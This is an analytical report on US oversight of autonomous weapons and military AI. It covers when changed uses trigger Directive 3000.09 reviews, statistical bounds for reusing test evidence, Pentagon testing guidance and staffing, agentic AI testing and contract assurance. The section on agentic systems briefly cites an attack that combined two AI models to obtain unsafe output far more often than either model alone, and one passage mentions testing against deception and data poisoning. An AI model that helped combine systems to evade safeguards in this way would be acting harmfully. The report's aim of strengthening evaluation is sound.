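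The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that Pentagon guidance requires programs to document why a weapon is exempt from review. Programs should do this before formal development and again before fielding. For many systems, these documents will be the only evidence that anybody considered the question, so an assessor should ask for both and compare the uses they describe. A program that is unsure whether its weapon is exempt can consult the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which supports the senior officials, but the directive doesn't require it to.

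### The clause on modified systems

The Department of Defense requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, its intended missions, operational environments or targets, or the countermeasures expected from adversaries "substantially differ" from the approved version "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". The modified weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding.

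This is a good re-review trigger. It covers three of the five headings in a declared use (function, operating conditions and targets), but it leaves out the human role. Suppose officials approve an autonomous weapon on the understanding that one operator will watch each aircraft, and the unit later gives one operator twelve aircraft to watch. The algorithms, mission and targets stay the same. The change arguably falls outside what the officials approved, but no item on the list covers it.

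The clause also applies to "modified versions" of approved weapons. A literal reader could say that using an identical weapon on a new mission creates no modified version to review. That reading seems too narrow, since three of the five items describe the weapon's intended use, not its design, but a program office in a hurry could adopt it.

"Substantially" has no definition either. Somebody has to compare the new use with the approval, which is possible only if the approval states its scope precisely and the new owner has a copy.

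The clause also covers only weapons that have already been through the senior review. For exempt weapons, combatant commanders are responsible for making sure a new use still fits the exemption. Under the directive, they may not let a weapon be "employed or modified" outside the exemptions without specific approval. They must also use both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons consistently with their design, testing and training. In principle, these rules prohibit a good deal of scope creep in the field, but they work only if a commander recognizes that the use has changed, often in the middle of an operation. The directive also doesn't require commanders to report their reasoning to anyone.

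### Four changes of use

| Change | Is a senior review due? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Arming an unarmed vessel | Sometimes | Who selects the targets, and whether the weapon only defends the vessel |
| Giving a supervised defensive weapon new targets | Usually not | Whether the targets are still equipment and the use is still defensive |
| Using an analysis tool to nominate targets | No, on the usual reading | Whether the software counts as part of a weapon system |
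| Removing an operator's approval step | Yes, unless the weapon is exempt | Whether the step disappears or only becomes shorter |

Officials once imagined Sea Hunter carrying missiles. The directive doesn't apply to such a vessel while it is unarmed. Once the Navy installs a launcher, the rules on testing and legal review apply. If an officer on another ship selects each target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the vessel's own software selects enemy ships to attack, the Navy needs both approvals.

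The difficult case is a gun to protect the vessel from attacking boats. If an operator supervises it, the gun could fall under the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels. But a vessel that scouts ahead of the fleet will often meet enemy boats, and its owners could describe many of those engagements as self-defense. It is also unclear whether a boat with a crew aboard counts as materiel, because the directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary for that term. The Navy should settle both points in writing before it fits the gun.

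Suppose the defensive weapon is a supervised gun that automatically shoots down rockets aimed at a base, and the base commander wants it to shoot down small drones as well. Drones are still materiel and the gun is still defending the base, so the exemption holds and no senior official has to review the change. The clause on modified systems doesn't require a review either, since the gun never had a senior review. But adding drones makes mistakes more likely, because rockets are easy to recognize by their speed and path, while a hostile drone can look much like a friendly one. Only ordinary testing would show how much the risk had increased. If the commander later wants the gun to fire at people climbing the fence, the exemption no longer applies and the gun needs both approvals.

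Reviewers are also under the most pressure when the weapon is a counter-drone system. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a September 28 memo from Hegseth told them to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. Under the November 5 version, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), officials record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force, JIATF-401. Recording that risk is fair, because delay does leave a base without defenses exposed. But neither article mentions a similar record for approvals based on thin evidence, and a reviewer who has to justify every refusal will probably refuse less often. The task force will also hold shared technical data and hazard assessments for weapon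 safety reviews, which could help reviewers as long as each assessment names the targets it covered.

Maven was an analysis tool whose use changed when its detections began to reach the artillery. In the usual view, the directive doesn't apply to the software because it is not a weapon system, and the services long ago approved the guns and aircraft that act on its output. The directive could apply if the software sent targets straight to an armed drone that attacked them without a person choosing them. The drone and the software would then together select and engage targets, which is the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system. A program office could still avoid the review by treating the two as separate products, so an assessor should describe the whole chain from sensor to weapon before asking whether the directive applies.

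The approval step is the clearest of the four. If the Army replaced the firing switch in its ATLAS gunsight system with a motor, it would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The directive expressly requires a senior review for autonomous weapons that are "modifications of an existing non-autonomous weapon system".

The directive is much weaker at catching cases where the time for human approval shrinks. A gunner whose time to check a target falls from twenty seconds to two is still selecting it, so the weapon stays in the same category. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service notes that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that human judgment doesn't have to mean manual control of the weapon. Two seconds could be appropriate for an incoming missile but quite inadequate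 for a truck on a civilian road.

Official statements can obscure which systems need a review. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official cites the directive to support the claim that people have always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous systems. The directive doesn't use that phrase, and its approval process exists for weapons that can engage a target without a person choosing it. An assessor should rely on the directive's text and the system's design documents.

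### The separate legal review

The legal review covers more systems than the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and defensive weapons exempt from senior review. Lawyers consider whether the United States could lawfully use a weapon at all, rather than advising a commander on a particular strike. The Department of Defense requires each service to review the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for compliance with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. A weapon that also needs senior approval gets a preliminary legal review before formal development and must have a completed one before fielding.

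Modifying a weapon reopens its legal review. New software that changes how a missile recognizes ships would naturally count as a modification. It is less clear whether using the same missile in a crowded strait instead of the open ocean would count, although the risk to merchant crews would be much higher. The directive lists the changes that require a new senior review but gives no such list for the legal review, referring instead to the department's separate law-of-war and acquisition directives. An assessor should read those and the owning service's regulations, then compare the new use with the one the lawyers considered, because a favorable opinion about attacking warships far from land is little evidence that using the missile in the strait would be lawful.

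Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is broader. It requires countries that have joined the protocol to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Pairing an unarmed drone with an old mortar is arguably a new method even though neither item is new. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its military services could use the same test in their own reviews.

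Under the corrected memo, Vincent reports, completed legal reviews of counter-drone weapons now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The correction also removes a line about having that deputy help coordinate a fielding review. The Pentagon didn't explain the change, which may be administrative, but anyone looking for one of these reviews now has reason to ask the task force as well as the service.

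### Should software that directs weapons count as a weapon?

CSIS proposes treating targeting software as a weapon system. It wants the department to write this policy into regulation and then into doctrine, tactics and training.

Under the proposal, Maven would count as a semi-autonomous weapon system because people still choose the targets, so it would still need no senior review. But it would need a legal review and would come under the directive's rules on realistic testing, on monitoring after fielding, and on using a system only as its testers and trainers intended. These requirements would be useful, since there is little public evidence that Maven met them when it moved to the artillery.

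Requiring a weapons review for everything that affects who gets hit would be too broad, because it would include weather forecasts and fuel records. A workable limit might be software that names, ranks or matches targets for a strike. Even that would cover tools that staff officers change weekly, so the testing rules would have to allow small changes without a full new test.

The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS instead said that the operator and the commanders above them, not the software, must answer for whether an AI tool is used lawfully. They should answer for a bad strike, but a commander can be fully responsible for a tool that nobody has tested in its new role and still not know how often it is wrong.

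Horowitz told NOTUS that his team had drafted the 2023 text to adapt to new technologies. He was not especially worried about a revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable for a missile, whose failures its users will see, but less so for targeting software. If the software nominates the wrong target and nobody questions it, the strike looks successful until someone investigates the site.

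AI tools that the directive doesn't cover fall under softer rules. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them meant to identify targets or improve tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. It also reports that the division that manages education on those tenets had filled three of its ten positions.

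The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But the tenets come from a 2021 memo, which GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR is not a department instruction. So a program that moves from analysis to targeting without becoming a weapon system has advice to follow but few requirements.

### Who decides, and what the public knows about past reviews

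Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. It also asked for more transparency and for clarity about who determines when a review is required. Who decides this matters for scope creep because the directive tells the services to submit any weapon that needs approval. The service that wants a weapon therefore also makes the first judgment about whether to seek approval.

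The drafters never presented the 2023 text as a tightening of the rules. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense, and Garamone (2023), in the department's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, says the core was unchanged. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) liked the flow chart and the working group because they turned a vague process into one officials could follow, but they also said the update imposed no major new limits. Critics and supporters largely agree on what the update did, so their dispute is about whether it was enough.

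The procedure is clear, but the public has no evidence of how officials apply it. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, a defense official declined to comment on individual systems. By March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons.

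This silence has several possible explanations. Few programs may have needed the review, since the exemptions cover the defensive weapons that militaries have automated the longest. Officials may have completed reviews in secret, or programs may have described their weapons as semi-autonomous and never applied. The public record doesn't show which explanations are correct or how often reviewers say no.

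A law for fiscal 2025 requires the defense secretary to report to Congress every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A law for fiscal 2026 adds legal reviews to that report. It also requires the secretary to tell the defense committees about any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

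The requirement to give a duration is a useful addition, because an urgent need should end and the directive doesn't require officials to say when. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The committees receive it after the waiver takes effect, so it can't prevent a hasty decision, but an official may take more care knowing that they must explain the decision to Congress within a month. An assessor working for the government should ask for these notices along with any approval.

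### The order to revise the directive

All of this is based on the 2023 text of the directive, which the president has told the Pentagon to replace. His June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, set a September 3 deadline for the update and requires annual reviews of the directive after that.

The White House left the content of the revision fairly open. The new text must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the memo's broader policy. That policy includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and making AI systems reliable, controllable, and rigorously tested. A revision could shorten the list of changes that require a new review, based on the first aim, or add changes in the human role to that list, based on the second.

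The annual review is sensible. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. But an approval from 2024 rests on the 2023 definitions, and if the directive is revised often, a weapon that was exempt then might not be exempt under a later version, or the reverse. Assessors should therefore record which version of the directive applied to each approval and exemption.

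NSPM-11 also ordered a policy on AI in national security systems generally, due on the same day as the new directive. That policy could matter more than the directive for a tool like Maven, because it could apply whether or not the software counts as a weapon. The memo gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing such systems, but it requires publication only "where appropriate".

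By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the revised directive. Just Security still described it as pending in late July. The revision may be late, or the Pentagon may have finished it without publishing it. If it is finished, Congress should know, because a fiscal 2024 law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The 2023 text is the one to use unless the Pentagon's directives website shows a newer version.

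### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress may put some of these rules into law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee also approved its version, which contains the main autonomous weapons provisions that Liang and NOTUS covered.

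The Senate text would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving those weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Incident reports would be especially useful to an assessor, because a wrong engagement is often the first evidence that a weapon is being used for a job its tests didn't cover.

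The bill would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from the directive, but the bill would apply it to planning, so it could cover targeting software that the directive leaves out. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain what such judgment would look like. Clicking on a ranked list might therefore be enough. The bill could at least require the department to say, for each tool, what information the person using it has and how long they have to decide.

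O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Horowitz supports such legislation and told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by enshrining the human's central place in decisions to use force. A law would also be harder to change than a directive, which the deputy secretary can rewrite.

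None of these provisions appears to be law yet. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) was addressed to the leaders of both committees on October 6, which suggests that they were still working on the bill. The Washington Sun reported in early December that Congress was still weighing whether to add stricter chip export controls to the bill. The autonomous-weapons provisions could change or drop out before a final vote. The waiver notices, however, will continue whatever the Pentagon puts in the new directive, because the fiscal 2026 law applies to Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive".

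## Working out how far old test evidence supports a new use

Somebody has to decide how far the old tests support a new use, whether or not that use triggers a weapons review. Much of that decision is arithmetic. The examples here use the imaginary convoy drone, with illustrative numbers.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose the drone completes 300 test runs without missing a roadblock. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails will often get through 300 runs. If the chance of failure on each run is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) starts from the same formula. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which n clean runs would occur only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close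 to 3/n for more than about 20 runs.

For 300 runs without a miss, the upper bound on the drone's miss rate is about 1 percent. But suppose 280 of those runs were on desert roads and only 20 were in towns, and the Army now wants to use the drone in towns. The bound for towns is about 14 percent. A drone that missed a roadblock on one run in ten would still complete 20 town runs without a miss about one time in eight. Using the 1 percent figure for towns assumes that towns are no harder than the desert, which nobody has shown.

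To support a limit as strict as 1 failure in 10,000 runs, the drone would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, or more than four years of testing at 20 runs a day. If it failed once along the way, the total would rise to about 47,000.

The same formula works for wins. The software won all five bouts in the AlphaDogfight final, but that supports only a win rate above about 55 percent, even if the bouts were independent. They probably weren't, since all five were against the same pilot.

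Independence matters just as much for the drone. If the team flew 30 runs on each of ten roads, and runs on the same road gave nearly the same result, the evidence would be closer to ten trials than 300. The upper bound on the failure rate after ten clean trials is about 26 percent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how a cautious assessor can include this doubt in the calculation, by allowing for dependence between tests that would make a long clean record likely even for an unreliable system.

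The assessor should also check what the original tests counted as a failure. The 300 runs counted as clean because the drone missed no roadblocks, but the mortar team needs to know how often it mislabels trucks, which nobody scored. If the developers kept the video, someone can score the truck labels from it, which is much cheaper than flying again.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a log that makes this possible by recording each decision's input, software version, and conditions, along with a later judgment of the right answer. In one example, a self-driving car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two false alarms and two misses. A log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same if all four were misses. They found that assessors using such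 coarse records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. The type of error matters when a use changes, because a miss is worse for the convoy driver, while a false alarm is worse for the mortar team.

It is sometimes hard to work out afterward what the right decision was. If the car's monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. This is harder after a mortar strike, because nobody can watch where the truck would have gone.

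### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Testers usually put plenty of targets on a test range because a test with few targets takes a long time to produce useful results. Real roads may have very few targets. Suppose the drone's truck detector flags 95 percent of army trucks and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else.

| Out of 10,000 objects (illustrative) | Test range, 20% are targets | Civilian road, 1% are targets |
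|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 1,900 | 95 |
| False alerts | 160 | 198 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 92% | 32% |
| Share of all objects labeled correctly | 97% | 98% |

The detector is equally good in both places, but on the civilian road about two of every three alerts are wrong. A single accuracy figure can mislead. Overall accuracy (last row) is slightly higher on the road, where a detector that never raised an alert would score 99 percent.

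*DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the Pentagon's rules for operational testing, directs programs to plan for measures that include recall (also called sensitivity) and precision (the share of alerts that are correct). Precision from a test range shouldn't go into the file for a new use unless the file also records how common targets were on the range. An assessor who knows the sensitivity s, the false-alarm rate f and the share of targets r in the new place can recalculate precision as sr / (sr + f(1 − r)).

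The result depends on how accurate the two rates are. A busy town has more things that look like army trucks than a desert does, so the false-alarm rate would probably rise as well, and 32 percent would then be too optimistic.

### From error rates to expected harm

The next step is to multiply the failure rate by exposure (how often people use the system) and severity (how much harm an error does). Severity here combines the chance that an error kills anyone with the number of people it then kills.

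| Illustrative figures | Driver choosing a road | Mortar team choosing a target |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per use | 1% | 1% |
| Uses per year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors per year | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that an error kills | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 |
| Deaths when it does | 1 | 2 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.05 | 1 |

The mortar team uses the drone a tenth as often as the driver does, but the expected harm is 20 times higher. The error rate would have to fall to 1 in 2,000 to bring that harm down to the driver's level. Supporting that rate would take about 6,000 error-free trials in the new conditions, and the program has 20.

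The severity figures are usually guesses, so analysts should repeat the calculation with a high and a low value. If the new role looks much riskier under both, the exact numbers hardly matter. An average can also obscure a rare disaster, such as a strike on a full school, so they should list the worst plausible error separately. To be fair, they should compare the drone with what the mortar team does now, since a soldier with binoculars also makes mistakes. If the drone makes fewer, refusing to use it could lead to more deaths.

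Nobody will ever run 6,000 trials with a mortar team, and the military fields crewed weapons after far fewer. But testers of those weapons also rely on knowledge of how the weapon works and on a trained person who can notice when something looks odd. If a program can't run that many trials, its managers need to state what other knowledge they are relying on.

### What can carry evidence across

Some of the old test runs may still support the new use. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) offer a way to give old evidence partial weight, and object to the common habit of reusing all of it or none. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven safely in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer.

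In the example, the assessor wants to show that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios in summer. The assessor starts out 80 percent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90 percent confident that summer is no worse than winter. The method uses the most pessimistic assumptions that fit those beliefs. As a result, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 summer ones. If the car also has 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence from about 84 to 90 percent, but more winter driving soon stops helping.

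Other programs can't assume the same rate of roughly eight old trials to one new one. Most of the confidence in this case existed before the first test, and summer was the easier season, with adverse conditions in 9 percent of scenarios compared with 14 percent in winter. Military uses often widen in the other direction, from easier conditions to harder ones. Under this method, the drone's old runs count for little or nothing without the belief that the new setting is no worse than the old one, which would be hard to argue for a town under fire compared with a quiet desert road.

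Simulation can cover far more conditions than live trials, but a million simulated runs all share the simulator's mistakes. The best check is to use the simulator to predict the results of live runs before they take place. Comparing failure counts is slow, since after 20 live runs without a failure, testers still can't distinguish a 1 percent failure rate from a 10 percent one with much confidence. Comparing something measured on every run, such as the distance at which the drone first detects a roadblock, is quicker. The live runs also have to include the new conditions, such as towns, because a simulator that is accurate for the desert may be wrong about them.

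If the new drone has the same radio and battery, their test records may also still apply at the same temperatures and loads. Reusing component evidence works less well for software that learns from data. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's strong benchmark results don't establish that the whole system behaves correctly, because information can change or get lost as it passes between parts. It recommends writing down what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. An assessor could then check whether the new use breaks any of those assumptions.

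Physical limits usually carry over best. A two-kilogram drone could kill someone by falling on them, but its weight and top speed limit how hard it can hit, whatever its software does. The limit also has to apply to the harm in question. The drone's light weight, for example, doesn't protect a truck driver from the mortar.

A run-time monitor, like the one planned for the neural-network wingman, intervenes if the system crosses a set limit. Zheng and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a simpler, mathematically verified controller then takes over. Evidence about the monitor can remain valid when the software it watches changes, because a limit such as a minimum altitude stays the same for every version. But the monitor can only enforce rules it can measure, so it can keep the aircraft above 50 meters but can't stop the software from mistaking a farmer's truck for an army truck.

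The safety filter on the X-62A test jet passed all 14 of its test points. If these had been random trials, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 19 percent. But the pilots deliberately tried to break the limits in some of them, so the tests were probably more informative than random ones. Counting trials isn't useful for evidence like this, so an assessor should ask why the engineers chose those points and whether a new pilot or mission would add others.

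### Enemies, updates and tired operators

All these bounds assume that future uses come from the same mix of conditions as the tests, but an enemy will try to change that mix. If a certain pattern of camouflage netting fools the drone, it might account for one failure in 1,000 random trials, but an enemy who discovers it will put it on every truck. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires tests against deliberate deception and against poisoned data (data that someone has tampered with to corrupt the model). Those tests show how the system performs against the tricks the testers thought of, but they don't give a failure rate for other tricks. The record should therefore list the attacks the team tried and state that the system's performance against others is unknown.

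Software updates are a more ordinary problem. Under the rule in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. By that standard, the X-62A's 21 flights look like weak evidence, since engineers changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight. If each version flew about once, one flight without a failure only puts an upper bound of 95 percent on that version's failure rate.

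That is stricter than most engineers would accept, because many changes leave most of the software's behavior unchanged. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) allows some credit for an earlier version if the assessor can justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates compare. A team can support such a belief by rerunning a fixed set of old tests after each change. If the software learns from data, it is harder to know which behavior a small change has not affected, so the set should include cases that seem unrelated to the change.

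The way people use the system also changes. Suppose the software is wrong 1 percent of the time, and a careful operator catches 80 percent of its errors. An uncaught error then occurs in 0.2 percent of uses. If the operator comes to trust the software and catches only 20 percent of its errors, that figure quadruples to 0.8 percent, even though the software hasn't changed. A test with new operators and engineers nearby would not have shown this increase.

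Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that operators approve more recommendations both when a system improves and when approval becomes routine. A high approval rate therefore can't show that supervision is working. The researchers suggest recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. A unit could also plant known errors in training exercises, count how many the operators catch, and repeat the test after six months of use.

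### The Pentagon's testing guidance

The Pentagon tests systems in two main stages: developmental testing, to find faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply, and operational testing, to check whether troops can use the system in realistic conditions. Each stage has its own guidance for autonomy and AI, and an assessor should know what that guidance leaves out.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that the weather, terrain, clutter and enemy actions an autonomous system might meet could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. No single test method can produce enough evidence, so the guidebook recommends combining simulation, mathematical analysis, live trials and run-time monitors. It also warns that teams can overestimate a system by testing it only in ideal conditions.

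The guidebook is advisory, and it excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". That would leave out Maven, and arguably the drone's truck labels once a mortar team uses them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published seven months earlier, is a more natural source of guidance on such tools.

The operational testing manual has more force, and some of its rules help directly with a change of use. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. Test plans must cover how a system's performance is changing and how this relates to earlier testing. Program managers must set criteria for retesting a system after fielding. The required monitoring covers changes in "design or environment" but not in use, as with weapons that need no senior review. Programs can and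 should add a change of use to their own retesting criteria.

The manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the procedures for testing them aren't mature enough. It covers the kind of image detector that Maven began with, but not the language models that Palantir added later. Excluding these methods is honest, and better than applying a test method that doesn't work, but the Pentagon has kept fielding generative AI without waiting for the procedures. For now, an assessor of such a system has to ask the program's staff which test method they used and why the results are credible.

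### The office that checks the tests

The military services run most operational tests themselves, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees that testing from the Pentagon. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the director's office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that a review had found redundant and nonessential work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

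Sources differ on how many civilians the office had before the order. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82, CBS News gives 118, and a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives 126 authorized positions. Some of these figures probably include vacant posts. All three sources report that the order left 30 civilians.

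The office has since regained some positions, though unevenly across its groups. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The group covering space and strategic weapons fell from 14 positions to 3, then rose to 9. The group covering land warfare, which would presumably handle many ground robots, fell from 19 to 4, then rose only to 5.

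The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programs to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but staff said they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. An expert in naval warfare can check whether the sample size in a drone test is large enough, but would find it harder to notice that the test roads were unusually empty.

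The cuts also interrupted access to old evidence. The order stopped work on a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data, and staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data. That would help with the comparisons described here, since nobody can rescore old trials without the recordings.

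By July 31, 2026, outsiders could no longer read any of the office's unclassified annual reports on its website, according to the Office of Senator Warren. The letter strongly opposes the cuts, but it is easy to check whether the reports are on the website. A law for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, and in June the office was still analyzing its own workload. Until that is settled, an assessor shouldn't assume that an independent expert has looked at a program just because it is on the oversight list.

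### Testing software that acts as an agent

These methods are even harder to apply to agentic AI, which is software that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own tools and sources of information. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

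Richard and colleagues asked what such a promise can mean with current methods. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the practices make eight assumptions about the system under test that hold less well for agents. Three of these directly affect whether old evidence still counts.

The first assumption is that repeated trials are independent. An agent's early steps affect its later ones, so small differences can grow into quite different plans, and two staffs that give a planning agent the same problem may get different answers. Errors can also build up. If each step were right 99 percent of the time and no later step corrected a mistake, a 50-step task would come out right only about 61 percent of the time. Memory makes trials less independent because the agent doesn't start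 each one fresh. Testers can reduce this dependence by wiping the memory between trials, but then they aren't testing the system as people plan to use it.

Another assumption is that test evidence stays current until someone declares a change. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent tracks nearby ships for a naval task group. When a new officer comes on watch, the agent passes on its earlier guesses along with sensor readings, without marking which is which. Its behavior now depends on memories it didn't have during testing, but the software version is the same, so the usual rules wouldn't require a new test. The paper suggests keeping a frozen copy of the system as it was at approval and giving it a sample of the same live inputs, so testers can see how far the deployed system's behavior has drifted from the copy's.

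The remaining assumption is that a component's tested behavior is a good guide to its behavior in a larger system. The paper cites an experiment in which attackers got unsafe output less than 3 percent of the time from each of two AI models alone, but 43 percent of the time by using the two together. These numbers won't transfer to a military planning system, because the experiment involved a deliberate attack. But they show why good test results for two components can't replace a test of the combination.

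The paper's conclusions come mostly from reasoning about documents, and none come from tests of military agents. Classified programs may already have better methods, and many of the remedies the paper discusses come from recent research and are untried in command and control. It also leaves the measurement of human supervision largely to future work. Still, the point about memory hardly needs an experiment, since trials aren't independent if the software remembers the previous one.

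An assessor can still apply the 3/n rule to an agent by counting a whole mission as one trial and starting each mission with the kind of memory the agent would have built up in service. A mission might take a day, while labeling a truck takes a second, so a program may run only 30 missions. Thirty missions without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10 percent.

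## Writing assurance requirements tied to a declared use

A failure rate below one mission in ten is useful only if someone has written down which missions count. This is easiest when the contract is awarded, before anyone has a stake in a wider use, so the program should write down the declared use and its limits then, and name the person who will own the risk. Before fielding, the program should link each claim about the system to evidence and have someone outside the program check the links. After fielding, the system needs monitoring, triggers for a new review, and an official with the authority to withdraw approval.

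Most of these requirements already appear somewhere in American or British guidance. Getting them into a contract is harder.

### Putting the declared use in the contract

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, several of whom work in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, tie assurance to scope from the start in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). Under their framework, a program describes the mission need, expected use and foreseeable misuse early, if possible before development is far along. It then has to show that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope".

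For the convoy drone, that claim could still be true after the mortar team started using the truck sightings, but it would no longer help because it did not cover that use.

A contractor has to follow assurance guidance only if the contract includes it. The Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, applies when a contract calls for it. If the contract names no specific tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements apply. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through a hypothetical targeting program and finds a similar gap in the software pathway, where the detailed expectations for testing AI come from supplemental guidance, not from the pathway's core testing rules. A program office that wants those tests should cite the guidance by name.

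Britain has the same difficulty with JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on military AI. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that the directive's requirements to monitor an AI system's performance, and to keep assuring a model whenever someone modifies it, do not yet translate into concrete contract terms.

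Researchers often can't say early on how their work will eventually be used. JSP 936 deals with this by covering research at every readiness level but scaling the effort to the technology's maturity. An American research contract could likewise declare the use in one line, such as "laboratory and range tests only", with the full record due at transition. That line protects people only if it stays with the software, including when a company turns the research into a commercial product.

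Contractors also have a reason to write declared uses broadly, since a broad use means more customers and fewer reviews. Government buyers often want breadth too. The best safeguard is to require evidence for every condition, target and human role in the declared use, so that a broader use requires more testing. A company that writes "all weather", for example, would have to test in snow. This works less well against vague wording such as "support force protection", because nobody knows what test would show that software fails to do that. The contracting officer has to reject such phrases, but may not have the technical help to see why.

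### Linking claims to evidence

Kapusta and colleagues divide the work into three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. To prepare, the program splits its main claim into smaller ones and decides what evidence each needs and who will review it. It also writes the rules for later reassessment before it has any results to defend. To establish assurance, the program plans and runs an assessment, fixes the problems it finds and checks the fixes, repeating these steps until the designated reviewers accept the case. The maintenance phase lasts as long as the system is in use.

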